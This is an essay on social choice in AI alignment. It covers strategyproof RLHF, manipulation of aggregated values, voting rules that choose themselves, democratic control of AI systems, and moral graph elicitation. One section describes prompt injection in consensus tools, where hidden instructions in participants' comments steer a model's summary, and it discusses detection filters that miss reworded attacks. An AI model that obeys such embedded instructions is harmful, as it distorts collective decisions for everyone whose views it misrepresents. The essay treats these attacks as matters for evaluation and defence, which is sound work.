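Restricting the preferences people can have is another way to avoid the theorem's result. Suppose a panel of five decides how high the risk of serious illness must be before a chatbot tells a user to see a doctor. Their preferred thresholds, borrowed from a Stanford exercise, are 2%, 4%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Each member is less happy the further the result is from their own figure in either direction.

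| | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5.4 | 5 |
| The last member exaggerates | 2, 4, 5, 7, 27 | 9 | 5 |

If the system takes the mean, the member who wants 9% can get exactly that by answering 27%. If it takes the median, any answer of 5% or more from that member leaves the result at 5%, and a lower answer moves it further from 9%. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median and a family of related rules are strategyproof for preferences of this shape.

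### What strategyproof training costs

Reward models approximate the Borda count, so raters can gain from the same kind of lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each try to steer the finished model toward their own taste. In its model, a reply's value to a rater is a weighted sum of the reply's features, and the developers want the highest average value.

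In one example, two raters judge two replies. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. A balanced reply scores 0.5 on both features, while a dry one scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced reply wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the balanced reply appears to be worth nothing to her. Its apparent total drops to 0.5 and the dry reply wins. She gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5.

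A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF. The first rater pretends to get nothing from the balanced reply and so appears to be the worst-off person, whom the method is designed to protect.

A single liar can also do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case with two replies. One is excellent for everybody except the liar. The other is almost worthless to everyone but scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about. The liar claims to care about that feature as much as all the other raters together care about what they want, so a method that maximises reported welfare picks the nearly worthless reply. Capping how strong a preference any one rater can claim would prevent this in the example, but it would also give too little weight to people who really do feel more strongly than others.

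Requiring strategyproofness also has a drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value one further reply at 0.99, for a total of 9.9. Under an extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that use chance, a strategyproof method can only follow one rater, choose between two replies fixed in advance, or hold a lottery over such procedures. Following one rater yields a total of 1, and if the list of replies is long, pairs fixed in advance will almost always miss the shared second choice.

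To do better, the researchers restrict the problem and use medians:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. For every feature, take the median weight across raters.
3. Find all the medians that the data leave plausible, and train the model that does best under the least favourable of them.

They assume that the model can vary each feature independently, so adding detail never reduces warmth. A rater who lies about a feature is then in the same position as a member of the threshold panel, and gains nothing by lying if the estimates are perfect. With limited data, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit on that gain. The balanced and dry replies break the assumption because more detail comes with less warmth in them.

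Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method approaches the best possible welfare as raters and comparisons increase, but this depends on the median weight approaching the average. That happens when opinions are spread symmetrically, but it can fail when they aren't. In the earlier example, 60 people preferred X to Y by 0.1 and 40 preferred Y to X by 0.9. The median preference favours X by 0.1 while the average favours Y by 0.3, and adding more people in the same proportions changes neither figure.

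### Settling each question separately

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) obtain exact strategyproofness for a narrower problem. They set aside the difficulty of estimating preferences and assume that the system has each participant's reported weights and that the finished model always chooses between two responses. For each choice, the weights show which response a participant would pick. The system settles each choice separately, combining these picks by majority vote or by any other rule under which extra support never hurts a response.

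This procedure has been proven to be strategyproof and to give participants exactly what they want if they all have the same preferences. Exaggerating is useless because it doesn't change which side a participant is on. Since a participant's welfare is a sum over all the choices, voting dishonestly on one can't help with another.

In one version, a randomly chosen participant makes each choice. Developers don't have to run this lottery, because a single model can match its average results, or come as close as they like, by giving each response with the right probability.

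Ordinary RLHF also becomes strategyproof in this setting if raters always pick the response they like better and the training comparisons match the choices the model will face. Real raters are less consistent, so someone with a slight preference for one response could gain influence by always picking it. The result also describes a model that reproduces the raters' split, so it doesn't cover strong training toward the top-scoring response.

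Random choice doesn't guarantee any minimum share of the best possible welfare. In the example with X and Y, it gives lower average welfare than a coin toss, and much lower than always choosing Y. Wojtowicz and colleagues found smaller, limited welfare losses when they applied the method to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Some of the 2,387 people who had judged language model responses did worse under random choice than under a coin toss, but this also happened under RLHF and under a model that maximised total welfare.

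### Changing who takes part or what they believe

The median protects the threshold panel from a single dishonest answer, but not from a dishonest member who controls extra accounts. Two fake members who answer 100% raise the median from 5% to 7%, and four raise it to 9%. Paying people to be honest doesn't solve this either. According to Stanford, a well-known payment scheme that makes honesty the best strategy can fail if one participant poses as several.

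In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) criticizes voting theorists for concentrating on dishonest ballots and neglecting the many other ways to change a collective result. He defines manipulation as any action that alters society's combined values to produce an outcome that suits the manipulator. He classifies these actions by the three decisions that every system for aggregating values involves, and by whether they change the system's design or the people it measures.

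| Decision | Changing the design | Changing the people |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals, or frighten or trick them out of taking part |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Spread disinformation, or force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Divide people into groups that favour one side, as in gerrymandering | None (Baum treats hacking the count as a change to the design) |

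Design manipulation can be hard to recognise because designers can list several defensible rules, work out which is likely to produce the result they want, and adopt that one. A company could choose the verdict it prefers on the self-driving cars in the same way. Baum compares this with authoritarian governments holding sham elections to look legitimate. An evaluator can check whether the designers committed to the rule before they saw anyone's answers, since the rule itself doesn't reveal their motives.

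In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a very powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive. A second country spends its money on weapons and kills the first country's people, so the system adopts the values of the survivors. He thinks past violence already has a similar effect. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, and without genocide they would make up a larger share of the people whose values a system counts.

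Not every manipulation in this broad sense is wrong. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and so does open debate. Baum offers three tests for telling good from bad:

- whether society's existing collective decisions, such as its laws, support or forbid the action
- whether it improves or worsens the choice of who counts, how the system measures their values, or how it combines them
- whether it is right or wrong under an ethical theory that doesn't depend on anyone's vote

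The campaign for women's suffrage passes the second test because it improved the decision about who counts. Keeping eligible voters from the polls fails it. Killing people doesn't fail that test if only living adults count, since the dead no longer have standing. Killing fails the first test wherever a society has collectively outlawed it, but under a dictatorship it would fail only the third. Baum concludes that a system for combining values needs an ethical standard from outside itself. He also objects to propaganda and forced assimilation because they favor people with money and power over those with better arguments.

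He considers five responses. He rejects doing nothing wherever manipulation is a serious possibility. Designers can define which manipulations are acceptable, and governments, journalists and the police can then act against the rest. Designers could instead build a system that promotes people's welfare whatever their opinions, but someone could still tamper with its design or alter people's capacity for happiness. The fifth response is a hybrid that mainly maximises welfare and follows society's values where doing so reduces welfare only slightly. This limits how much harm a rigged vote can do, but makes whoever measures welfare the obvious target. For a system such as a health service's chatbot, loaded questions and fake accounts are more realistic threats than massacres. An evaluator can check the questionnaire for loaded questions and the participation records for fake accounts.

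### Instructions hidden in contributions

Consensus tools feed participants' comments to a language model as text, and the model may treat part of a comment as an instruction about how to do its job. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone writes such an instruction deliberately.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom to study how attackers can use text to amplify a viewpoint, suppress other people's opinions, or redirect the consensus. How well an attack works depends on how opinion is divided and on the attacker's rhetoric, so a tool that withstands attacks on a question where opinion is lopsided may fail on a different question.

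The voting stage may not protect against hidden text in members' opinions. The Habermas Machine uses those opinions both to draft statements and to predict how members would rank them, so if hidden text corrupted the predictions, even a fair count would combine false rankings. Having members rank the statements themselves would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't restore an argument that the attack had kept out of every draft.

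Gudiño-Rosero tests a defence that combines injection-detection software, a structured representation of each opinion, and further training by reinforcement learning. The structure helps because a form that records only a position and its reasons leaves little room for commands. But a model usually still has to read the original comment to fill in the form, and a participant's caveats may not fit. Detection is also difficult because honest participants may phrase legitimate requests as instructions, such as "please don't leave out renters".

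### Measuring the effect of a hostile minority

An evaluator can replace a small share of a system's real input with hostile input, rerun the system, and measure how much the output changes. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe related research on reward learning that assumes an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the comparisons. In some studies the attacker can only reverse raters' choices, while in work by Mandal and colleagues the attacker can also alter the material that raters compare.

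New participants with sincere views should move the result somewhat, so the evaluator needs a second run in which the same number of people honestly hold the attackers' view. Suppose 100 people's preferred thresholds for seeing a doctor are spread evenly from 0% to 10%, and the evaluator replaces five of them at random.

| Replacements | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Five people who want 10% and say so | 5.3 | 5.3 |
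| Five people who want 10% but answer 100% | 9.8 | 5.3 |

Lying raises the mean by about 4.5 percentage points and doesn't change the median. But the median can also be less stable than the mean. If 52 people want 2% and 48 want 9%, replacing five of the 52 with people who answer 9% moves the median from 2% to 9%, while the mean rises by only 0.35 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore test several divisions of opinion, including close ones.

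When the output is a choice among fixed options, a useful measure is the smallest number of hostile participants who can change the winner, which was four out of 100 in the scan example. For a reward model, the evaluator can count how many pairs of replies change order. For a consensus statement, readers who don't know about the attack need to judge which side it favours. The evaluator should collect these judgments over many runs, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose the readers judge that 12% of the original statements favour the attackers' side, 15% do after five sincere supporters join, and 40% do when those five also hide instructions. The instructions then account for 25 percentage points of the increase.

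Measures of resistance to manipulation are only as reliable as the attacks used in the test. A filter may stop every known attack and miss a reworded one, so testers should know how the defence works and be free to adapt their attacks. They should also count the honest contributions the filter rejects and check whether most of them come from one side.

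## Deciding who chooses the aggregation rule

Replacing a mean with a median protects the threshold panel from exaggeration, but it also changes the result when everyone answers honestly, from 5.4% to 5%. The members who want 7% and 9% do better under the mean, and the other three do better under the median. By majority vote, the panel would adopt the median. If it already uses the mean and can change its rule only by unanimous consent, it would keep the mean. The members can also disagree about whether to require a majority or unanimity, and they would need another rule to settle that by vote.

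The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this regress in a 1962 book on constitutions. Buchanan and Tullock then avoided it and concentrated on unanimous consent, as Barbera and Jackson (2000) observe in *Choosing How to Choose*.

### Rules that would choose themselves

One way to stop the regress is to look for a rule that would win a vote held under that same rule. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls this property self-selectivity.

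The Borda count lacks this property in the case of the 100 patients. After C2, the near-duplicate of C, was added to the list, the Borda count picked B, while a Condorcet rule (one that always picks the Condorcet winner) would have picked A. Suppose the patients know this and care only about which reply they get. The 55 who prefer A to B vote for the Condorcet rule, and the other 45 vote for the Borda count. With only two candidates, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so it loses to the Condorcet rule even when the patients use the Borda count to choose between them.

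Adding more rules to the ballot can change the result. Suppose someone adds a rule that copies the first choice of a patient whose favourite is C, and then another that does the same for a patient whose favourite is C2.

| Rules on the ballot | Borda points for the Condorcet rule | Borda points for the Borda count | Borda points for each other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Condorcet rule and the Borda count | 55 | 45 | none on the ballot |
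| Also the rule that picks C | 110 | 107 | 83 |
| Also the rule that picks C2 | 165 | 169 | 133 |

With all four rules on the ballot, the Borda count selects itself. Adding two rules that each let one patient decide for everyone changes the winner, just as adding C2 did among the replies, even though nobody would seriously propose such rules. Whoever draws up the list of rules can therefore influence which one wins.

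Koray's full test rules out this kind of luck by requiring a rule to select itself over every finite list of rivals, whatever people's preferences are. People are indifferent between rules that would pick the same option, and a rule counts as selecting itself if at least one way of breaking those ties makes it the winner.

A Condorcet rule passes whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but it can fail when majority preferences form a cycle. For the 23 voters from the earlier example, instant runoff picked A, ranked pairs picked B and the Borda count picked C. If these voters choose between two of the rules at a time, instant runoff beats ranked pairs by 12 to 11, ranked pairs beats the Borda count by 13 to 10, and the Borda count beats instant runoff by 15 to 8. All three rules follow the majority when there are two candidates, so each would select a rival over itself in one of these contests.

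With all three rules on the ballot, each selects itself, because the voters rank the rules exactly as they rank the options. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko give a similar example with 19 voters, where four well-known rules pick four different options and each rule selects itself. Self-selection would not help those voters decide which rule to use.

Koray proved that, among rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that everyone ranks first, only a dictatorship passes the full test when there are three or more options. A dictatorship passes because no rule suits the dictator better than one that always follows the dictator's wishes. Other rules fail because a rule that always selects itself must satisfy a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of Arrow's conditions, which the Borda count violates. If some losing options are removed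 and the ballot has one voting rule for each option that remains, voters rank the rules exactly as they rank those options. A rule that selects itself must therefore pick the same winner from the short list as from the long one.

Koray and Slinko consider the full test too strong to be useful, since a rule must select itself even from a list of ridiculous rivals. They therefore allow only rivals that never pick an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. With at least three voters, this change lets just one more type of rule pass. That rule removes every option that is worse for everybody than some alternative, then picks the remaining option that a particular person likes least. Koray and Slinko defend it as efficient and responsive to everyone's opinions, and point out that it gives nobody an unfair advantage. But it puts one person at a severe disadvantage, which a health service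 could hardly justify to the patient concerned.

The test also assumes that people judge a rule only by its result. Koray and Slinko cite work by Nicolas Houy on people who care about rules for their own sake, such as voters who object to a dictatorship even when it would benefit them. If six of the 55 patients who prefer A voted for the Borda count because they thought it was fairer, it would beat the Condorcet rule by 51 to 49.

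### Rules that nobody has the votes to change

Barbera and Jackson propose a weaker condition, calling a rule self-stable if no alternative rule has enough support to replace it under the current one. They also assume that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on.

In their model, a group will vote on whether to change the status quo, and a rule is the number of votes a change needs. Members don't yet know how they will vote, but they know how likely each member is to favour change. If everyone is equally likely to favour it, everyone prefers simple majority rule to a higher threshold, even if that likelihood is only 1%. This is because, however the group splits, each member is more likely to be on the larger side, so each wants the larger side to win.

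Members who differ may be unable to settle on any rule. In one example, three of five members each have a 50% chance of favouring change, a fourth has a 37.5% chance and a fifth has about a 19% chance. The first three want a change to need two votes, the fourth wants it to need three, and the fifth wants it to need four. If the threshold is three, the first three members have enough votes to lower it to two, but the other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three. At four, everyone but the fifth member would vote to lower it, and nobody wants one or five, so no threshold is self-stable.

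Many constitutions make it harder to change the rules than to pass ordinary decisions. In California, however, school bonds once needed approval from two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000 voters lowered it to 55% through Proposition 39, which passed with 53.4% of the vote and so would have failed under the threshold it introduced.

Barbera and Jackson prove that a group can always keep simple majority rule for ordinary decisions if changing the rule requires unanimity. In their model, majority rule gives members the highest total chance of getting what they want, so no change can benefit everyone. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the rule may not be enough to preserve it. In a group of 16 where 11 members nearly always want change and five almost never do, the 11 have more than two-thirds of the votes and would lower the threshold for ordinary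 decisions below a majority.

Barbera and Jackson don't claim that stable constitutions are better than others. If changing a chatbot's voting rule required the consent of all 100 patients, one patient could keep a rule that the other 99 thought was harmful. The model also assumes that everyone has the same stake in each decision. The bus passenger with a weak immune system, who had far more to lose than the others, might reasonably want a veto instead of majority rule. Finally, the model takes the list of voters as given, so a company's paid raters could agree on a stable rule without asking anyone who uses the chatbot.

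### Agreeing on axioms instead of rules

People who can't agree on a rule may still agree on some of the properties it should have. In *Voting by Axioms*, Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023) propose making decisions directly from these properties, which they call axioms. They say that a set of axioms forces a result if every rule that satisfies the axioms would return that result for the given preferences.

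In the simple case of Ana, Ben and Chloe's disagreement about the medicine question, two axioms, treating all voters alike and treating all options alike, force a three-way tie. If we replace the full answer with the warning, the warning with the refusal, and the refusal with the full answer in each person's ranking, we get the same three rankings, held by different people, so no response can be placed above the others. The three people can reach this conclusion without agreeing on a voting rule.

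Most sets of axioms force a result only for some profiles. Schmidtlein and Endriss therefore rank several sets and use the highest-ranked one that forces a result. For example, the top set could contain only the axiom that a Condorcet winner must win, and the next could contain axioms that only the Borda count satisfies. This ranking amounts to a method Duncan Black proposed in 1958. For the 100 patients, Black's method picks A, with or without C2. The 23 voters have no Condorcet winner, so the method uses the Borda count and picks C.

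If the two sets were in the opposite order, the patients would get B when C2 was on the list. Someone therefore has to rank the axioms, and the ranking can matter as much as the choice of rule. Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest ranking individual axioms and then preferring small sets of highly ranked ones, or giving each axiom a penalty based on how hard it would be to persuade people to accept it. If people vote on the ranking instead, someone has to choose a rule for counting those votes, and the same problem returns. The method still has a practical advantage because it justifies each decision with principles people can discuss.

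Working out which outcomes a set of axioms requires can take an enormous amount of computation. Schmidtlein and Endriss recommend the approach mainly for important decisions in which a fairly small group chooses among a few options. It would suit a council choosing among five principles for a chatbot better than it would suit a chatbot choosing among countless replies.

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) show in *Axiomatic Choice* that a group can use axioms to make its decisions and still violate those axioms. They define a decision as a combination of a profile (everyone's preferences), a rule and a result, and an axiom as a condition that each decision either meets or violates. For example, the axiom "The Borda winner must win" concerns only the preferences and the result, while "We must use the Borda count" concerns the rule, including the results it would have produced if people had voted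 differently.

For the 23 voters, Black's method selects C, the Borda winner. This satisfies a voter who wanted the Borda winner to win, but not one who insisted on using the Borda count, because Black's method uses that count only when there is no Condorcet winner. Telling the second voter that the group used the Borda count would be deceptive, because it would falsely imply that the count would have decided the outcome however people voted.

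The problem can arise even when each axiom applies to one set of ballots at a time. Suppose one axiom requires A for Monday's ballots and allows A or B for Tuesday's. Another allows B or C for Monday's and requires C for Tuesday's. Voting by axioms picks A on Monday and C on Tuesday, which violates the second axiom on Monday and the first on Tuesday. Abramowitz and Mattei use an example of this form as a counterexample to a claim by Schmidtlein and Endriss, although that claim seems to cover only the profiles for which an axiom helps force the result. They also prove that the problem can't arise if every axiom concerns only preferences and results.

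An evaluator who sees one set of preferences and one output can check whether the output is the Borda winner, but not whether the system uses the Borda count. To find that out, the evaluator has to run the system on other sets of preferences or inspect its code.

Abramowitz and Mattei also discuss a 2005 proposal by Franz Dietrich, in which everyone names a rule and the group adopts the result that most of the named rules would give. Suppose 45 patients name the Borda count, 30 name a Condorcet rule and 25 name instant runoff. With C2 on the list, the Borda count gives B but the other two rules give A, so A wins by 55 to 45 even though the Borda count has the most supporters. The patients don't have to agree on a rule, but someone still has to decide to combine their rules in this way.

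### Preferences about how preferences are used

People can also have preferences about how a system should treat their other preferences. A patient might want a chatbot to ignore anything she asks for while she is frightened, or to count her long-term goals more heavily than her passing wishes. AI safety researchers call these meta-preferences.

A system could start with a default method for reconciling one person's conflicting preferences, such as a weighted sum, and change the method if the person has strong meta-preferences about it. This would give people some control over how the system interprets their preferences. But designers would still choose the default and decide how strong a meta-preference must be to change it.

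Critics worry that such a system could lock in poor reasoning. A patient who wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds may also be certain that a chatbot should never use advice from doctors. If the chatbot adopts that meta-preference as part of its method, medical evidence can no longer correct the original mistake. The danger is greater if the system is powerful and its method is permanent, because people might later learn to reason better about their values but be unable to apply what they learned.

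A designer could give less weight to meta-preferences that people hold confidently despite being badly informed. Someone would then have to identify those preferences, which again requires a standard from outside the people's own views. A more modest safeguard is to ask people again periodically and let them revise their earlier instructions. This helps only if the system hasn't already shaped what they know or stopped them from hearing objections.

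Meta-preferences also can't settle disagreements between people. If 55 patients want the chatbot to follow the majority and 45 want a veto for anyone who finds a reply unacceptable, the health service still needs a way to choose between the two rules.

### Giving the decision to an accountable body

In practice, the regress usually ends when someone with recognised authority decides. For example, Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council settle how much weight different groups get. They want such questions settled democratically partly because developers could otherwise use technical arguments to override what the public wants. They also acknowledge that most people an AI system affects aren't machine-learning experts, so advocacy groups or regulators with the necessary expertise may have to represent them.

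Someone must appoint the council or decide how to select its members. Choosing them by lottery limits favouritism, but someone still has to define the pool. A council's authority therefore can't come from an endless chain of earlier votes. It more plausibly comes from features people can check now, such as whether they know who made a decision and why, whether they can challenge it, and whether they can replace the people responsible. The engineer who secretly counted each clinician's answer 20 times would fail all of these checks, however good the chatbot's advice became.

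An evaluator can check most of this from documents, which should show who set up the council, what it may decide, how members can lose their positions, and when it must review its decisions. Barbera and Jackson's results suggest also checking how the council can change its own rules. If a narrow majority can change them at any time, it may do so after every result it dislikes.

### Degrees of public control

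Bachmann and colleagues describe the Democracy Levels framework as a way to distinguish degrees of participation in AI governance, from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. For example, the health service could involve patients in several ways, from asking their opinions on its chatbot's voting rule to letting them choose the rule together.

| What patients can do | Evidence an evaluator would need | What the service can still do |
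|---|---|---|
| Give their opinions | Records of who took part and how their answers affected the decision | Ignore them |
| Choose a rule, which the service may reject with public reasons | The patients' choice, the service's reasons and a way to contest them | Reject the choice |
| Choose a rule that binds the service | A commitment made before the vote, someone able to enforce it, and tests showing that the chatbot follows the rule | Decide when to hold a vote and what the options are |
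| Also set the questions and change the procedure | Questions that patients raised against the service's wishes, and an independent budget | Withdraw the chatbot |

If a service reports only how many patients took part, readers cannot tell where it belongs in this table, because a council of 30 can make a binding decision and a survey of ten thousand people can change nothing.

People may also have a lot of control over one decision and none over others. Bachmann and colleagues identify decisions throughout an AI system's development that the public has an interest in, beginning with whether to build it at all. Later decisions include which data to collect, who labels them, what kind of model to use and what to train it to do. The patients could fully control the voting rule without ever having had a chance to say that they would rather have more nurses than a chatbot. Even people who supply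 training data, for example by writing online reviews, often don't realise they are contributing and have little influence over how developers use the data.

An evaluator should assess each decision separately. The research organisation Metagov has developed a framework that matches each stage of AI development with ways to gather public input. The Collective Intelligence Project has tested public deliberations that it calls alignment assemblies.

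### Legitimacy and good outcomes

Supporters of public control argue that a system needs more than good rules to be legitimate. People will continue to disagree about values, and some will get a chatbot that follows principles they reject. If they had a fair say in choosing the voting rule, they have a reason to accept the result that they wouldn't have if a company had imposed the rule. They would have this reason even if the company would have chosen the same rule. Supporters can also argue that people often know more than developers do about how a system affects their own lives, and that decision-makers who can lose their positions have a stronger incentive to correct mistakes.

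Others argue that outcomes matter more. A patient with a cold needs good medical advice, and a properly conducted vote does not make bad advice any better. Public deliberation takes time and money, and people with free time and strong opinions may dominate it. Its decisions can also harm people who have no vote, such as future generations or the residents of other countries. On this view, the health service should use whichever procedure produces the best results, even if that is a panel of unelected experts.

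The argument from outcomes is strongest for factual questions, where patients have little reason to insist on a vote. It is weaker for value questions, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death. Someone who says that experts would choose a better rule for value questions has to say what makes it better, which is what the patients disagree about. The importance of good outcomes therefore doesn't by itself entitle a company to choose the rule for combining people's values, but it does justify limits on what a vote can do, particularly to people who can't take part.

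### When the company keeps the final say

A company can run a fair public process and still control the result. It may select the participants and the questions, decide when to ask, reject an answer it dislikes, or retrain the model a month later.

A company has reasons to keep some power to intervene. It may be legally responsible for the product, and it may discover a danger that the public didn't know about when it voted. But if the company can overrule any decision for any reason, the public is only giving advice. Under a narrower power, the company could act only on grounds stated in advance, would have to publish its reasons, and would have to end the intervention after a fixed period unless the council approved it.

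An evaluator can find out how much power the public has in practice by looking at cases where the public and the company disagreed. Suppose a company records its own position before each of 20 council votes, and the council reaches the same conclusion in 17 of them. In the other three, the company follows the council once and overrules it twice. The company could truthfully report that it acted in line with 90% of the council's decisions, although it deferred to the council in only one of the three cases where they disagreed.

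If the council and the company never disagree, an evaluator can't tell from their record what the company would do in a conflict. The evaluator should then find out which questions the council tried to raise and whether the company kept any of them off the agenda, because a company can safely promise to obey every vote if it allows votes only on matters it doesn't care about.

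## Comparing the main proposals against the criteria

A company could skew an evaluation by leaving out any criterion its system would fail, so the list of criteria needs as much scrutiny as the scores. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) probably has the most explicit published list for language models, which it uses to grade three existing methods and the new one it proposes.

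### Six criteria for an alignment target

The criteria apply to the alignment target, which is the data structure, such as a reward model or a constitution, that developers train a model to satisfy. A good target should be:

- **Fine-grained.** It gives definite guidance on how to behave in a particular situation.
- **Generalizable.** The values people express carry over to situations nobody asked them about.
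- **Scalable.** The target contains wiser values as more people take part.
- **Robust.** Even someone with plenty of money or influence would find it hard to change the target.
- **Legitimate.** The people a model affects recognise and endorse the values behind it.
- **Auditable.** People can explore the target, see where it came from and find out which values shaped a given answer.

Klingefjord and colleagues fault RLHF on three of these criteria. It isn't robust, because someone could bribe the raters or sway them politically. It is hard to audit, because nobody can tell which values lie behind a rater's choice or how one comparison affects later answers. It has little legitimacy in practice, because a few paid contractors make the comparisons under instructions from an even smaller group of employees. A developer could run it more legitimately, however.

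Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a language model to make many of the comparisons. The model receives two responses and a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the response that fits better. Developers then train on these picks. Klingefjord and colleagues think this method shares RLHF's problems and isn't fine-grained either, because several principles can apply to one answer and there is no rule for which takes priority. They consider Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public supplies the principles, more legitimate but still vague. For example, one of its principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

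*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is more favorable to constitutions, arguing that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. Both views can be right, because people can read the principles without being able to tell which of them produced a particular answer.

Factual correctness isn't among the six criteria. If people's values rest on a mistake, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds, a target could record those values in detail, resist bribery and have everyone's endorsement, and the model would still learn the mistake. The scalability criterion comes closest to preventing this, because it requires values to become wiser as the group grows. But Klingefjord and colleagues rely on participants to judge what is wise, so Baum's objection to measuring a crowd's wisdom by the crowd's own opinion applies here too.

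### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues' own method, moral graph elicitation, collects values instead of preferences or general principles. They use "value" to mean something a person looks for in a choice because it matters in itself. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Only intimacy is a value in this sense, because opening hours are just a practical matter.

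The method works as follows:

1. **Interview.** A participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask and says what a chatbot should consider in answering it. GPT-4 then asks follow-up questions. If the participant offers a slogan, it may ask what good thing the slogan protects, or when the participant has lived by it.
2. **Values card.** GPT-4 turns the answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits the card until satisfied.
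3. **Judging which value is wiser.** GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the character became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns.
4. **Moral graph.** If a majority say yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and labels it with a context, such as advising someone in distress.
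5. **PageRank.** An algorithm that Google's founders designed to rank web pages by their links ranks the values in each context.

PageRank can pick a different winner from a count of votes. Suppose people are comparing values for dealing with a child who won't do homework. Thirty judge patience wiser than obedience, and 20 judge curiosity wiser than patience. Patience wins on direct votes. In the usual version of PageRank, every value starts with 0.15 and passes 85% of its score to the value judged wiser than it. Obedience ends up with 0.15, patience with 0.28 and curiosity with 0.39, so curiosity wins. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by following a chain of recommendations instead of holding a popular vote.

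They also say they don't want to aggregate values, because averages and votes lose context and cut off moral learning. But taking a majority vote on each arrow and then running PageRank is an aggregation rule, and an evaluator can test it like any other. For example, an evaluator could check how few people can change the winner, since changing a single arrow at the end of a chain can move a large score.

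### The trial on 500 Americans

The trial used a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three questions: what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do homework, and what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. Half finished within 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. With three stories each, the 500 participants made at most 1,500 judgements, an average of no more than 15 per arrow.

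Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two deliberations with similar samples on Polis, the voting platform used for Collective Constitutional AI. Their method scored higher on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy. Some of that advantage may come from the interview, because people may enjoy a long conversation about what matters to them more than voting on other people's one-line statements, regardless of how their answers are used.

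The evidence on the other criteria is more limited. For robustness, the researchers had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening message was. People who began with slogans were just as likely as others to say that the process captured what they cared about. This suggests that the interview doesn't alienate them, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to rig the graph. The researchers leave the study of malicious participants to later work.

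The researchers tested generalizability by showing people values from their own question mixed with values from the other two, and asking which would be wise to apply. People picked 38.2% of the values from their own question and 38.3% of the rest, and the researchers conclude that the values carry over. But software had already selected the values most similar to each participant's own, which would narrow any gap. A value that suits an abortion question and a homework question equally well may also not be very fine-grained, so the same result could count for the method on generalizability but against it on how fine-grained its values are.

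The scalability analysis used 60 conversations with people who said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more judgements came in, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the criteria, designed the method and graded it themselves, so an independent test would carry more weight. It could start with the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, so an evaluator could show half the participants a story that runs in the opposite direction. If majorities approve of both versions, the graph's arrow between the two values reflects good storytelling. The researchers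 found only one small cycle in the graph, which is reassuring if GPT-4 wrote enough stories in both directions for cycles to appear. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial can't show how such a model would behave.

### Collective Constitutional AI in full

In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues went further by training and testing a model. Their participants matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography, but the recruiting company's tools didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race. Participants first saw 21 statements from the researchers, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

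Each statement's score was the product of the two opinion groups' rates of agreement. The median score was 0.70, and the lowest score among those included in the constitution was 0.723. Since neither rate can exceed 1, at least 72.3% of each group agreed with every included statement. This requirement was stricter than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But it doesn't protect a minority that the software doesn't identify as a separate group.

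Disagreement was generally mild. The researchers measured it as 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed with a statement. The median score was 0.25, which is what a statement would get if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. Klingefjord and colleagues suspect that vague wording explains some of the agreement, since two people can both accept that an AI "should always do the right thing" and mean different things by it.

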